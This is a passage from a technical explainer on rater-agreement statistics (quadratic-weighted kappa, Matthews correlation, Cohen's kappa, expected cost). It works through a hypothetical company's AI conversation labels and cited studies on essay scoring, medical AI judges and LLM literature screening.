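Warrens also shows that QWK is 0 whenever one rater's low and high ratings are spread in exactly the same way over the other rater's levels, however often the two agree. In one pair of three-level tables with 30 items each, the raters agree on 10% of items in the first table and 67% in the second, yet QWK is 0 for both. Linear-weighted kappa is −0.14 for the first and 0.20 for the second. In the second table, the raters largely agree on which items belong in the middle, but not on which of the others are low and which are high. The covariance of their levels is therefore 0, which makes QWK 0.

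Warrens concludes that anyone who wants a single index for an ordinal scale should use linear weights. This advice is reasonable for a five-level quality score on which most items get a 3. It matters less for the company, whose most common level is at one end of the scale.

Exactly mirrored totals are unusual in practice, but Doewes and colleagues show that where agreements fall on the scale can decide whether a system passes. They trained a model on student essays from the public ASAP dataset. On one essay question, scored from 0 to 3, the model matched the human score on 66% of essays and had a QWK of 0.765. The researchers then edited the agreement table, moving most of the matches to a score of 1 while keeping the number of matches the same, and QWK fell to 0.599, below the 0.70 threshold. When they swapped the 1,000 matches at one score with the 5 at another, QWK rose to 0.855.

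QWK does not show recall at each level. The company's AI has a recall of 0.92 at level 0, 0.55 at level 1, 0.50 at level 2 and 0.60 at level 3, so it correctly labels only about half of the conversations at levels 1 and 2.

### Lenient weights and long scales

The second sample's value is higher with quadratic weights than with linear ones, which is typical. Warrens found the same in 19 of 20 published tables, as van Oest (2023) notes in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*.

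When every error is between adjacent levels on a scale of three or more, quadratic-weighted kappa is always higher than linear-weighted kappa. A one-level error has a weight of 1 under both schemes, so the observed total is the same. The total expected by chance, if the raters labeled independently, also includes errors of two or more levels, which have more weight when squared. This makes the expected total larger with quadratic weights, so the observed errors are a smaller fraction of it and kappa is higher.

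Linear and quadratic weights both set the penalty as the distance raised to some power. For the second sample, weighted kappa rises from 0.63 with a power of 0.5 to 0.79 with a power of 3. Van Oest derives the exact condition under which kappa rises with the power, which again depends on how well raters avoid large errors compared with small ones. The paper also gives formulas for estimating kappa under other weights without the original data, but they work only if the first study reports some extra figures. High powers suit tasks in which only large errors do harm, which isn't true of the company's queue.

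QWK also tends to increase with the number of levels on the scale, as Brenner and Kliebsch showed in 1996. Suppose two raters use all the levels equally often, agree on 60% of items and differ by one level on the rest. Their QWK is 0.70 on a three-level scale, 0.90 on a five-level scale and 0.98 on a ten-level scale. With more levels, the disagreement expected by chance is much larger, so a one-level difference is small by comparison. Linear-weighted kappa also rises, from 0.55 to 0.75 and then 0.88. Whether the increase is justified depends on what a level means. One point out of ten is a small difference in an essay mark, but if each of ten levels triggered its own response, a one-level error would still trigger the wrong one.

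Doewes and colleagues tested this on the ASAP essays. Two people had scored each essay, and the researchers combined their scores in three ways: by taking the higher score, the mean or the sum. They then trained models to predict the result. For the first essay question, their best type of model gave these values:

| Score to predict | QWK | Linear-weighted kappa | Unweighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
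| Higher of the two | 0.720 | 0.600 | 0.502 |
| Mean | 0.714 | 0.609 | 0.525 |
| Sum | 0.784 | 0.599 | 0.347 |

Summing the scores raised QWK and lowered unweighted kappa, even though the essays and human scores did not change. On the same question, a simpler model would have failed the 0.70 rule with the higher score (0.67) or the mean (0.66) but passed with the sum (0.74). Linear-weighted kappa was the steadiest of the three, though not on every question. On the third question, it fell from 0.596 with the higher score to 0.543 with the sum.

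The critics may be too hard on QWK here. Doubling every score leaves QWK unchanged, because the observed and expected squared distances both quadruple, so the sum has no advantage over an exact mean. The gap most likely comes from rounding means and predictions to whole points, which throws information away. Some of the higher QWK would then be a real benefit of the finer scale. Even so, a threshold set for one scale doesn't carry over to another. A fixed threshold also ignores errors in the human scores themselves, which limit how high any system's QWK can go, as Uto (2026) argues in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*

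In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) tested how dataset size, score imbalance and score range affect QWK. Using one public essay dataset and several synthetic ones, they found scenarios in which QWK was unstable or misleading. The company's second sample shows similar instability. If the AI had correctly given level 3 to the two urgent conversations that it labelled level 0, a change to one per cent of the labels, QWK would be 0.81 instead of 0.75.

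Albatarni and Elsayed recommend variants of AC2, a coefficient that Kilem Gwet designed to be less sensitive to imbalance. AC2 gives partial credit as weighted kappa does, but its estimate of chance agreement falls when one label dominates, which makes it steadier. With quadratic weights, the company's AI has an AC2 of 0.92. But an AI that gave every conversation level 0 would have an AC2 of 0.83, far above the 0.70 that essay scorers have to reach, even though its QWK would be 0. That is a serious drawback for a queue in which the rare labels matter most, and it makes QWK's sensitivity to imbalance partly an advantage.

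The company can deal with most of these problems by reporting the number of levels on the scale, the weights, and linear-weighted kappa alongside the quadratic version. Comparisons are safest between AI systems that labelled the same conversations on the same scale.

### Missed critical errors

A validation of an AI judge in medicine shows that a respectable QWK can be far from the figure that matters. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models interpret series of brain scans taken over months or years. A language model judges the open-ended answers. To check this judge, two neuroradiologists graded 60 answers, covering six reasoning steps in each of ten tumour cases, without seeing its grades or each other's. Each grade consisted of a quality score from 1 to 5 and a yes-or-no flag for a critical error, such as placing a tumour on the wrong side of the brain.

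| | Judge and reviewer 1 | Judge and reviewer 2 | Reviewers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK for quality | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Kappa for critical errors | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

On quality, the judge's agreement with the two specialists is fairly close to their agreement with each other. On critical errors, its sensitivity (recall) was 0.48 against reviewer 1 and 0.54 against reviewer 2, with no false positives against either.

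The published ratios fit only one plausible set of counts. Reviewer 1 flagged 31 answers, reviewer 2 flagged 28, and the judge flagged 15, all of which both reviewers also flagged. These counts also reproduce the published kappas. The same arithmetic gives 26 answers that both reviewers flagged. Of the errors reviewer 1 flagged, reviewer 2 caught 84% and the judge caught 48%. Of those reviewer 2 flagged, reviewer 1 caught 93% and the judge caught 54%.

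This can happen because the flag is separate from the quality score, so QWK doesn't include it. Also, a 1 on the quality scale means a critical error, but a judge that gives a 2 to an answer that deserves a 1 is only one level off and receives the smallest penalty for a disagreement.

The pooled figure also hides differences between the reasoning steps. On the third step, which covers how a finding changed between scans, the reviewers had a QWK of 0.94 with each other, but the judge had only 0.48 and 0.36 with them. On the last step, which covers the overall conclusion, the reviewers reached only 0.31 with each other. These values are rough because each step had only ten answers. But a low value for the judge on the third step points to a weakness in the judge, since the reviewers agreed closely there, while a low value on the last step may only mean that the task is ambiguous.

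The 95% confidence interval for the judge's QWK with reviewer 1 is wide, from 0.56 to 0.86. Reviewer 1 also rescored the answers after the researchers had settled the grading rules, which may have increased agreement between the two reviewers. These limitations do little to explain why the judge missed about half of the critical errors. If it misses a similar share on the rest of the benchmark, the published critical-error rates are too low.

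QWK was still a sensible choice for the quality scores. It measures how far apart the scores are on average, and here the judge's scores were usually not far from the specialists'. To measure separately how well the judge detects dangerous mistakes, Lan and colleagues also report sensitivity and specificity.

Adding more statistics helps only if they cover what QWK leaves out. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, lists several of QWK's weaknesses, including its fixed quadratic penalty, and also reports Kendall's tau and weighted F1. Kendall's tau compares how two raters rank the items, so it misses a constant offset between them. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of all the levels in proportion to how common each level is. Level 3 would have 5% of the weight in the company's data, so an AI that never used level 3 correctly could lose at most 0.05 for that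 level, even though all ten people who needed an immediate response would have to wait.

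## How Matthews correlation scores unordered categories

The conversations in the company's second sample also have category labels. With the reference in the rows and the AI in the columns, the invented figures are:

| Reference category | AI: general | AI: privacy | AI: self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 172 | 4 | 4 | 180 |
| Privacy | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Self-harm | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
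| Total | 184 | 9 | 7 | 200 |

The AI matches the reference on 180 conversations, so its accuracy is 0.90. An AI that labelled every conversation "general" would also score 0.90. Matthews correlation (MCC) helps distinguish the two because it measures whether the AI's labels change when the reference's do.

### Two categories

The original MCC is for two classes. Treating self-harm as one class and everything else as the other gives 3 true positives, 5 false negatives, 4 false positives and 188 true negatives. The formula is

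MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

which here is 544 / 1,440.5, or 0.38.

This is Pearson correlation applied to labels written as 0 and 1. Give each conversation a 1 if a rater labels it self-harm and a 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the share of 1s, which is b = 0.035 for the AI and p = 0.04 for the reference. Their variances are b(1 − b) and p(1 − p). The two raters' numbers multiply to 1 only for a true positive, so the covariance is TP/n − bp, where n is the number of conversations. Pearson correlation is therefore

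r = (TP/n − bp) / √(b(1 − b) × p(1 − p))

or 0.0136 / 0.0360 = 0.38. Multiplying the top and bottom by n² turns this into the first formula, because TP × n − (TP + FP)(TP + FN) simplifies to TP × TN − FP × FN.

MCC is 1 when every label matches and −1 when every label is wrong. It doesn't depend on which class is called positive, whereas F1 is 0.40 when self-harm is the positive class and 0.98 when "other" is. Like QWK, it stays the same if the raters are swapped, so it doesn't show the direction of the errors.

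### Three or more categories

Gorodkin extended MCC to any number of categories in 2004. Write b for the AI's share of each label and p for the reference's share. Then

MCC = (accuracy − chance agreement) / √((1 − Σb²)(1 − Σp²))

Chance agreement is the same quantity as in Cohen's kappa, and only the denominator differs. For the company's table, chance agreement is 0.832, 1 − Σb² is 0.150 and 1 − Σp² is 0.185, so

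MCC = (0.900 − 0.832) / √(0.150 × 0.185) = 0.41

*Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (Grandini, Bagli and Visani, 2020) gives the same formula in counts, which is useful for checking software. For this example, the result is (180 × 200 − 33,284) / √(6,014 × 7,392), which is again 0.41.

The multi-class formula is still a correlation. Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, show that it comes from adding up the covariances and variances of the two-class comparisons, one for each category:

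| Comparison | Covariance | AI variance | Reference variance | Two-class MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General against the rest | 0.0320 | 0.0736 | 0.0900 | 0.39 |
| Privacy against the rest | 0.0223 | 0.0430 | 0.0564 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm against the rest | 0.0136 | 0.0338 | 0.0384 | 0.38 |
| Sum | 0.0679 | 0.1504 | 0.1848 | |

Dividing the summed covariance by the square root of the product of the two summed variances gives 0.41. Common categories have more influence because their labels vary more. "General" accounts for 47% of the covariance and self-harm for 20%, so the company still needs to look at self-harm recall, which is only 3 in 8.

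The company's first sample had an accuracy of 0.92 and an MCC of 0.75. The second sample's accuracy was almost the same, but the AI found only 5 of 12 privacy conversations and 3 of 8 about self-harm, compared with 24 of 30 and 6 of 10 in the first.

Grandini and colleagues note that with more than two categories, the lowest possible MCC lies somewhere between −1 and 0, depending on the number of categories and how common each one is. MCC can also rise when the AI makes an additional mistake, which can't happen with two categories. Suppose the reference puts one item in category A, seven in B and one in C, and the AI gets everything right except six of the Bs, which it labels A. MCC is 0.400. If the AI labels the seventh B as A too, MCC increases to 0.411, because the AI's labels now vary less and the denominator shrinks by a larger proportion than the numerator. The effect is small and the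 table is extreme, but this is a reason not to choose between systems on a difference of 0.01.

### Why numbering the categories doesn't matter

MCC needs only the number of matches and the totals for each label. It has no distance between categories, so giving them different numbers, or listing them in a different order, changes nothing. QWK does change with the numbering:

| General | Privacy | Self-harm | QWK | MCC |
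|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

In the first row, the penalty for confusing "general" with self-harm is four times the penalty for confusing it with privacy. In the last row, the two penalties are equal. These penalties follow from an arbitrary choice of numbers, not from a decision by the company about which mistake is worse.

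For escalation levels, ignoring distance is a disadvantage, as it is with a plain count of mismatches.

### When MCC is undefined

An AI that always answers "general" has an accuracy of 0.90 and a chance agreement of 0.90, so the numerator of its MCC is 0. Its labels never vary, so 1 − Σb² in the denominator is also 0. Its MCC is therefore 0/0, which is undefined.

When the human reviewer or the AI gives every item the same label, the formula becomes 0/0, and the common convention is to score it as 0. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) justify the 0 for two classes by putting a tiny number ε in the empty cells and letting it shrink. The numerator shrinks in proportion to ε and the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so their ratio approaches 0. A score of 0 also makes practical sense because an AI that gives every conversation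 the same label provides no information about any of them. If all the items fall in a single cell, Chicco and Jurman use 1 when the label is right and −1 when it is wrong.

There is a good case for writing "undefined" instead, because a score of 0 can also come from an AI that uses all the labels but whose choices are unrelated to the reference. A developer would look for a different fault in that system. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2026) reanalysed results from language models that screened studies for medical reviews. One model rejected all 4,496 articles, including 172 relevant ones, and their table gives its MCC as "NaN" (not a number). Another accepted three irrelevant articles and no relevant ones, for an MCC of −0.005. Replacing "NaN" with 0 would rank the first model above the second, although neither found a relevant article.

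The case for reporting MCC as undefined is stronger when the reference uses only one label. Madeyski and colleagues point to a software-engineering benchmark in which two of 24 reviews contain only relevant papers. MCC is undefined for every model on those two, however well it performs, and a score of 0 would penalize the model for a gap in the sample. The company should therefore report such results as undefined and say which rater used a single label. If it needs a number for an average, it can use 0 and say how many zeros it filled in.

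MCC is unstable when the AI gives almost every conversation the same label. For example, an AI that answers "general" 199 times and "self-harm" once has an MCC of 0.22 if the self-harm label is right, but −0.02 if that conversation belongs in "general".

### MCC and rare categories

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 for two-class problems, especially when one class is much larger. If "general" is the positive class, the AI that always answers "general" has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95. MCC uses all four cells of the table, and Chicco and Jurman argue that it is high only if the system correctly labels most positives and most negatives.

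Another argument for MCC is its constant-baseline property, which means that guessing can't raise it on average. If someone shuffled the AI's 200 category labels at random among the conversations, the expected MCC would be exactly 0, as it would for any other mix of two or more labels. Expected accuracy would be 0.83 for the AI's present mix and would rise towards 0.90 as more of the labels became "general". Someone who optimizes accuracy can therefore gain by guessing the common label more often.

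This property fixes the score for guessing, but MCC above 0 still depends on prevalence. With specificity meaning the share of negatives that the AI leaves unflagged, the two-class formula can be written as

MCC = (recall + specificity − 1) × √(p(1 − p) / (b(1 − b)))

If self-harm becomes rarer while recall and specificity stay the same, p falls faster than b, because the AI keeps raising false alarms on other conversations. MCC then falls even though the AI is as accurate on each kind of conversation as before. Comparing MCC between queues with different shares of self-harm can therefore mislead.

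Prevalence has a further effect if a developer uses MCC to decide how readily the AI should flag something. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated 100,000 items from two overlapping groups and chose the cutoff that gave the highest MCC. They then repeated this with the positive group making up a smaller share:

| Prevalence | Recall at the best MCC | Specificity at the best MCC | Recall at the best robust MCC |
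|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 2.5% | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The two groups overlapped equally at every prevalence, but the cutoff with the best MCC found 77% of positives at a prevalence of 30% and only 32% at 1%. At 30%, that cutoff flagged items whose features were at least 1.7 times as likely in the positive group as in the negative group. At 1%, the features had to be nearly 20 times as likely. Holzmann and Klar show that F-scores and Cohen's kappa have the same weakness.

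Their robust MCC adds a tuning parameter that limits how strict the best cutoff can become. The last column of the table sets this parameter to 0.1, which keeps recall at about 0.7 even at 1% prevalence.

The extra recall comes with many more false alarms. At 1% prevalence, the cutoff with the best ordinary MCC finds about 315 of the 1,000 positives and raises roughly 600 false alarms. The robust version finds about 704 and raises roughly 7,000. This may be acceptable for a self-harm flag that a reviewer can check in a minute, but it wouldn't be if each flag sent somebody to a person's home. The tuning parameter therefore depends on how many false alarms the company will accept for each extra positive found, and the company would have to set it before seeing the results.

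### The cost of each kind of error

MCC has no setting for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, calculates it for many systems on 1,000 items, 100 of them in the rare class. One system finds all 100 and raises 90 false alarms, while another finds only 50 but raises none. Both have an MCC of 0.69. The second makes fewer errors, but the first is better if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If the rare class were self-harm, few people running a support queue would consider the two systems equally good.

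Ferrer also objects that MCC favours systems that use one label much more than the other. On 1,000 items split evenly between two classes, a system that makes 250 errors, 125 in each direction, has an MCC of 0.50. A system that makes all 250 errors in the same direction has an MCC of 0.58. Ferrer considers this arbitrary because how often a system chooses a label is neither good nor bad in itself. The objection goes slightly too far, because if all 250 errors are misses, every flag the second system raises is correct, compared with 75% for the first, and this raises its MCC. Whether it should score higher for that depends on how the company uses the flags.

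Ferrer's alternative is expected cost. The evaluator sets a cost for each kind of error, multiplies it by how often that error occurs and adds up the results. Ferrer then divides the total by that of the system with the lowest expected cost among those that give every item the same label. A normalized cost below 1 means the AI does better than that system, and above 1 means it does worse.

For the company's category table, "general" is the cheapest single answer under both of these sets of costs:

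| | Every error costs 1 | Missed self-harm costs 10, other errors 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the AI's labels | 20 | 65 |
| Total cost of always answering "general" | 20 | 92 |
| Normalized cost | 1.00 | 0.71 |

If all errors are equally serious, the AI does no better than a system that never reads the conversations. If missing self-harm is ten times as serious, the AI reduces the total weighted error by 29%. Its MCC is 0.41 in both cases.

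Expected cost also lets the company replace the prevalence in its sample with the prevalence it expects in the real queue, and include an action that isn't one of the categories, such as asking a person to decide. But people may disagree about the costs. With two classes, a set prevalence and no cost for correct labels, the disagreement is about one number, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The company can calculate the result for several values of that number and see whether its preferred AI system changes.

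### Weighted MCC

Madeyski and colleagues give the positive class more weight in MCC. They consider this necessary for literature screening because a wrongly rejected study can be permanently lost from a review, whereas a wrongly accepted one only takes a researcher some time to read. They multiply the counts of true positives and false negatives by a weight w, then calculate MCC as usual.

They compare two models with a weight of 10:

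| | Llama3-Athene 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found | 47 | 82 |
| Relevant studies missed | 125 | 90 |
| Irrelevant studies accepted | 82 | 281 |
| MCC | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Weighted MCC | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Ordinary MCC can't separate the models. The weighted version prefers the smaller one, which misses 35 fewer studies and accepts 199 more irrelevant ones.

The choice between MCC and weighted MCC matters in larger datasets too. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark of nine language models on 24 software-engineering reviews. The two metrics ranked different models first in 55% of the reviews where they could calculate both. In one review of 9,695 articles, the model with the best MCC missed 43.9% of the relevant studies, while the one with the best weighted MCC missed 5.8%. The top-ranked model typically changed at a weight of about 2.7, and always below 7. Madeyski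 and colleagues therefore suggest a default weight of 10, but they want researchers to ask the people affected how serious a missed study is, and to test several weights.

Weighting the positives by 10 has the same effect on MCC as adding nine copies of every positive item to the sample. Weighted MCC is therefore ordinary MCC at a higher prevalence, not a measure of the cost of errors. In one of Madeyski and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT-4 missed 16 relevant papers and accepted 17 irrelevant ones with a stricter cutoff, and missed 14 and accepted 35 with a looser one. If each miss counts as ten false alarms, the stricter cutoff has a slightly worse error total, 177 against 175, but its weighted MCC is much higher, 0.33 against 0.20. Madeyski and colleagues defend this result because the stricter cutoff saves a lot of reading and adds two misses. Expected cost is the better measure for someone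 who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm.

A weighted value also can't be compared with an unweighted one. For self-harm in the company's table, a weight of 10 raises MCC from 0.38 to 0.49, although the AI still misses five of the eight conversations. Weighted MCC is useful for comparing systems on the same sample with the same weight, but the usual significance tests for MCC don't apply to it, as Madeyski and colleagues acknowledge.

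### Other versions of multi-class MCC

Some researchers report a macro-averaged or micro-averaged MCC, and neither is the same as Gorodkin's. The macro average is the plain average of the two-class MCCs for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The usual micro average adds up the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives across all categories and then applies the two-class formula.

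Tamura and colleagues show that this micro average is just rescaled accuracy. For K categories it equals (K × accuracy − 1) / (K − 1), which is PABAK with chance agreement fixed at 1/K. The company's AI and the AI that always answers "general" both get 0.85. The micro average therefore lacks MCC's main advantage on an imbalanced sample. Tamura and colleagues also define a second micro average, which adds up covariances and variances instead of counts and is identical to Gorodkin's.

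The macro average for the company's AI is 0.41, the same as Gorodkin's MCC to two decimals, but the two can differ more. In one imbalanced example from Tamura and colleagues, the macro average is 0.59, Gorodkin's MCC is 0.67 and the usual micro average is 0.81. If a report gives "multi-class MCC" without a formula, the figure could be any of the three.

### Confidence intervals

Tamura and colleagues derive confidence intervals for all these versions. Their method calculates how much MCC would change if each cell of the table changed slightly, and combines this with how much the cells would vary between random samples. For the company's MCC of 0.41, it gives a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.62.

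MCC can't exceed 1, so its sampling distribution is often lopsided, and a symmetric interval may fit badly. Tamura and colleagues therefore also use Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1. They calculate the interval on that scale and convert its ends back. The company's interval is then 0.18 to 0.60, so even with 200 conversations the result is compatible with anything from a weak to a fairly strong association.

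They tested the intervals on 100,000 simulated samples for each of several sizes. In one scenario, where the rarest of three classes made up 6% of items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value this often:

| Items in the sample | Gorodkin's MCC | Gorodkin's MCC with Fisher's z | Macro average | Macro average with Fisher's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.4% | 95.3% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
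| 100 | 93.2% | 95.1% | 87.2% | 88.2% |
| 400 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| 800 | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The macro average does worst in small samples, probably because a class with three or four items has as much influence as the largest class. Fisher's z helped less in another imbalanced scenario, where coverage for Gorodkin's MCC with 50 items rose only from 92.3% to 92.8%. Tamura and colleagues don't conclude that either method is better.

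The same approach gives an interval for the difference between two systems that labelled the same items. Tamura and colleagues applied it to a neural network and a group of dermatologists who sorted skin lesions into six categories. Gorodkin's MCC was 0.79 for the network and 0.71 for the dermatologists, with a 95% interval for the difference from 0.05 to 0.11. A company choosing between two AI systems should calculate this interval, because the systems' separate intervals can overlap even when one system is reliably better.

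## Why kappa and Matthews correlation differ on the same labels

On the company's second sample, the AI's category labels have a Matthews correlation (MCC) of 0.41 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. The two formulas differ only in the denominator, and their values are close here because the AI uses each category about as often as the reference does. When the AI's category frequencies differ from the reference's, kappa is closer to 0 than MCC.

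### The same numerator

With two classes, the formulas are

κ = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / (A + B)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(A × B)

where A = (TP + FN)(FN + TN) and B = (TP + FP)(FP + TN). A is the number of items the reference flags times the number the AI leaves unflagged. B is the same product with the two raters swapped.

Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, divide the shared numerator once by A and once by B. κ is the harmonic mean of the two results, and MCC is their geometric mean, with a minus sign if both results are negative. The harmonic mean of two positive numbers never exceeds their geometric mean, so |κ| ≤ |MCC|. Unless κ and MCC are both 0, they are equal only when A = B, that is, when both raters flag the same number of items.

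In Rao and Callison-Burch's example, the reference flags 10 of 100 items. The AI flags 5 of those 10 and nothing else, so TP is 5, FN is 5, FP is 0 and TN is 90. The numerator is 5 × 90 = 450, A is 10 × 95 = 950 and B is 5 × 90 = 450. Dividing the numerator by A gives 0.47, and dividing it by B gives 1. κ is the harmonic mean of these two ratios, 0.64, and MCC is their geometric mean, 0.69.

Rao and Callison-Burch treat the gap between κ and MCC as a measure of how far the AI's flagging rate is from the human's. The ratio of κ to MCC is 2√(AB) / (A + B), where A is the AI's flagging rate times the share of items the human doesn't flag, and B is the human's flagging rate times the share the AI doesn't flag. The ratio therefore depends only on the two flagging rates. If an AI flags 5% of items and the human flags 10%, κ is 0.93 times MCC, however many of the AI's flags are right.

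The gap is a weak signal, though. In another of their examples the AI flags 60 items and the reference 50, yet κ is 0.400 and MCC is 0.408. For κ to be half of MCC when the reference flags 5% of items, the AI would have to flag about 42%. The gap also can't show whether the AI flags too much or too little. Suppose two more systems label the same 100 items as the AI in the first example, which is system C here:

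| | System C | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, of 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Items flagged | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| κ | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

System C misses half of the cases and system E misses none, but they have the same κ and the same MCC. System D is the best of the three by κ and the worst by MCC. If the flag were for self-harm, most people running a support queue would choose system E, but they could not identify it from either statistic. A company that wants to know about drift can read the number of items flagged from the table's totals.

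### Correlations that repeat one another

Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and MCC are the same number on two-class labels, as long as each rater uses both labels. Researchers often report several of these correlations when they compare an AI's scores with human scores, but with two classes the extra ones add no information.

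Phi is an older name for Pearson correlation on two-class labels, and so for MCC. Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, also equals MCC on these labels. All the unflagged items share one average rank and all the flagged items share another, so ranking just replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order. This doesn't change a Pearson correlation.

On two-class labels, Kendall's tau-b equals MCC. Tau-b is calculated from pairs of items. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same item higher, and discordant if they put different items higher. With two classes, a concordant pair is always a true positive with a true negative, and a discordant pair is always a false positive with a false negative, so there are TP × TN concordant pairs and FP × FN discordant pairs. The difference is the numerator of MCC, and tau-b's correction for ties gives the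 same denominator. System C has 450 concordant pairs and no discordant pairs. The reference labels put the two items in different classes for 10 × 90 = 900 pairs, and the AI labels do so for 5 × 95 = 475, so tau-b is 450 / √(900 × 475), or 0.69, the same as its MCC.

Reporting all five correlations on two-class labels therefore provides no more evidence than reporting one. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting at most one of them. This redundancy may be less common than their warning suggests, because the papers in their audit of 24 that reported several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the correlations differ.

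They also differ with three classes. The three average ranks are evenly spaced only if the lowest and highest labels are equally common, so Spearman correlation usually departs from Pearson. MCC, which doesn't use the numbering, can differ from both. The company's second sample shows the two-class and three-class cases, with general, privacy and self-harm numbered 0, 1 and 2 in the last column:

| | Self-harm against the rest | All three categories |
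|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Spearman | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| MCC | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| κ | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Only MCC and κ are worth reporting in the last column, because the first three values there depend on an arbitrary numbering. In the first column, κ matches the five redundant statistics only after rounding, because the AI flagged 7 conversations and the reference flagged 8.

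*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) points out that the inequality between κ and MCC holds for any number of categories. Let b and p be the shares of each label in the AI's labels and the reference's. MCC's denominator is the geometric mean of 1 − Σb² and 1 − Σp², which can't exceed their ordinary average. That average can't exceed κ's denominator, 1 − Σbp, because Σ(b − p)² can't be negative. The two denominators are equal when the AI and the reference use each label at the same rate. The paper gives a different reason for the inequality, that chance agreement (Σbp) is lower than both Σb² and Σp², but this isn't always true. If the reference splits items 90 to 10 and the AI splits them 60 to 40, chance agreement is 0.58 and Σb² is 0.52.

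### The case against kappa

Delgado and Tibau argue that nobody should use κ to compare classifiers, because a worse classifier can get a higher κ. One of their examples is a series of three-class tables. In each table, the classifier labels one item from every class correctly. It puts A items from the first class in the second and A² items from the second class in the third. Every other kind of error occurs once.

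| A | Items | Correct | Chance agreement | MCC | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 117 | 3 | 11.4% | −0.39 | −0.10 |
| 25 | 657 | 3 | 4.4% | −0.45 | −0.04 |
| 50 | 2,557 | 3 | 2.1% | −0.47 | −0.02 |
| 75 | 5,707 | 3 | 1.4% | −0.48 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 10,107 | 3 | 1.0% | −0.49 | −0.01 |

The share of correct labels falls from 2.6% to 0.03%. MCC falls with it, but κ rises towards 0.

κ rises because chance agreement shrinks. In the last row, the classifier and the reference so rarely favour the same class that independent raters with their totals would match on only 1% of items. A classifier that got every item wrong would have a κ of −0.0104, and this one has −0.0101. It is almost as bad as κ allows, but κ has very little room below 0. MCC is more informative here. A strongly negative value means that the errors follow a pattern, and renaming the classifier's labels would correct nearly all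 of them.

But these classifiers are all worse than chance, and nobody would choose between them. The same is true of Delgado and Tibau's other examples. In each family of tables where κ starts to rise as errors accumulate, it is already negative by then. With two classes, an extra error can never raise a positive κ. Their examples are a good reason not to rank systems by negative values of κ, but they don't justify dropping κ for systems that people might use.

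MCC can fail the same test at positive values. In the nine-item example from the previous section, one more mistake raised MCC from 0.400 to 0.411, while κ fell from 0.18 to 0.13, as it should. Opitz shows that neither statistic is monotone with several classes, so additional errors can raise either one. In Opitz's example, they raise MCC from 0.00 to 0.07 and κ from 0.00 to 0.02.

Opitz finds κ slightly easier to interpret than MCC. A κ of 0.40 means that the AI's agreement with the human reviewers is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. MCC has no equally simple interpretation, and Opitz shares Ferrer's objection that it favours systems that spread their predictions unevenly across the labels.

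Another advantage of κ is that it has a simpler form than MCC when the evaluator reweights the table so that every category is equally common. κ then becomes average recall across the categories, rescaled so that guessing scores 0. In the company's second sample, recall is 0.96 for general, 0.42 for privacy and 0.38 for self-harm, an average of 0.58. Guessing among three categories gives an average of 1/3, so the reweighted κ is (0.58 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.37. This value doesn't depend on how common each category is, which helps when comparing queues, but here it depends heavily on 12 privacy conversations and 8 about self-harm.

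The choice between κ and MCC tends to matter less on real systems than the argument implies. Opitz recalculated both statistics for the eight leading systems in a 2017 contest to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The two values never differed by more than 0.02, but some ranks changed. The system with the highest accuracy ranked third by κ and fifth by MCC, with a value of 0.47 on both.

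### High agreement with a low kappa

A more common complaint is that κ is sensitive to prevalence, so it can be low even when two raters agree on almost everything. This is usually called the prevalence paradox, or kappa paradox.

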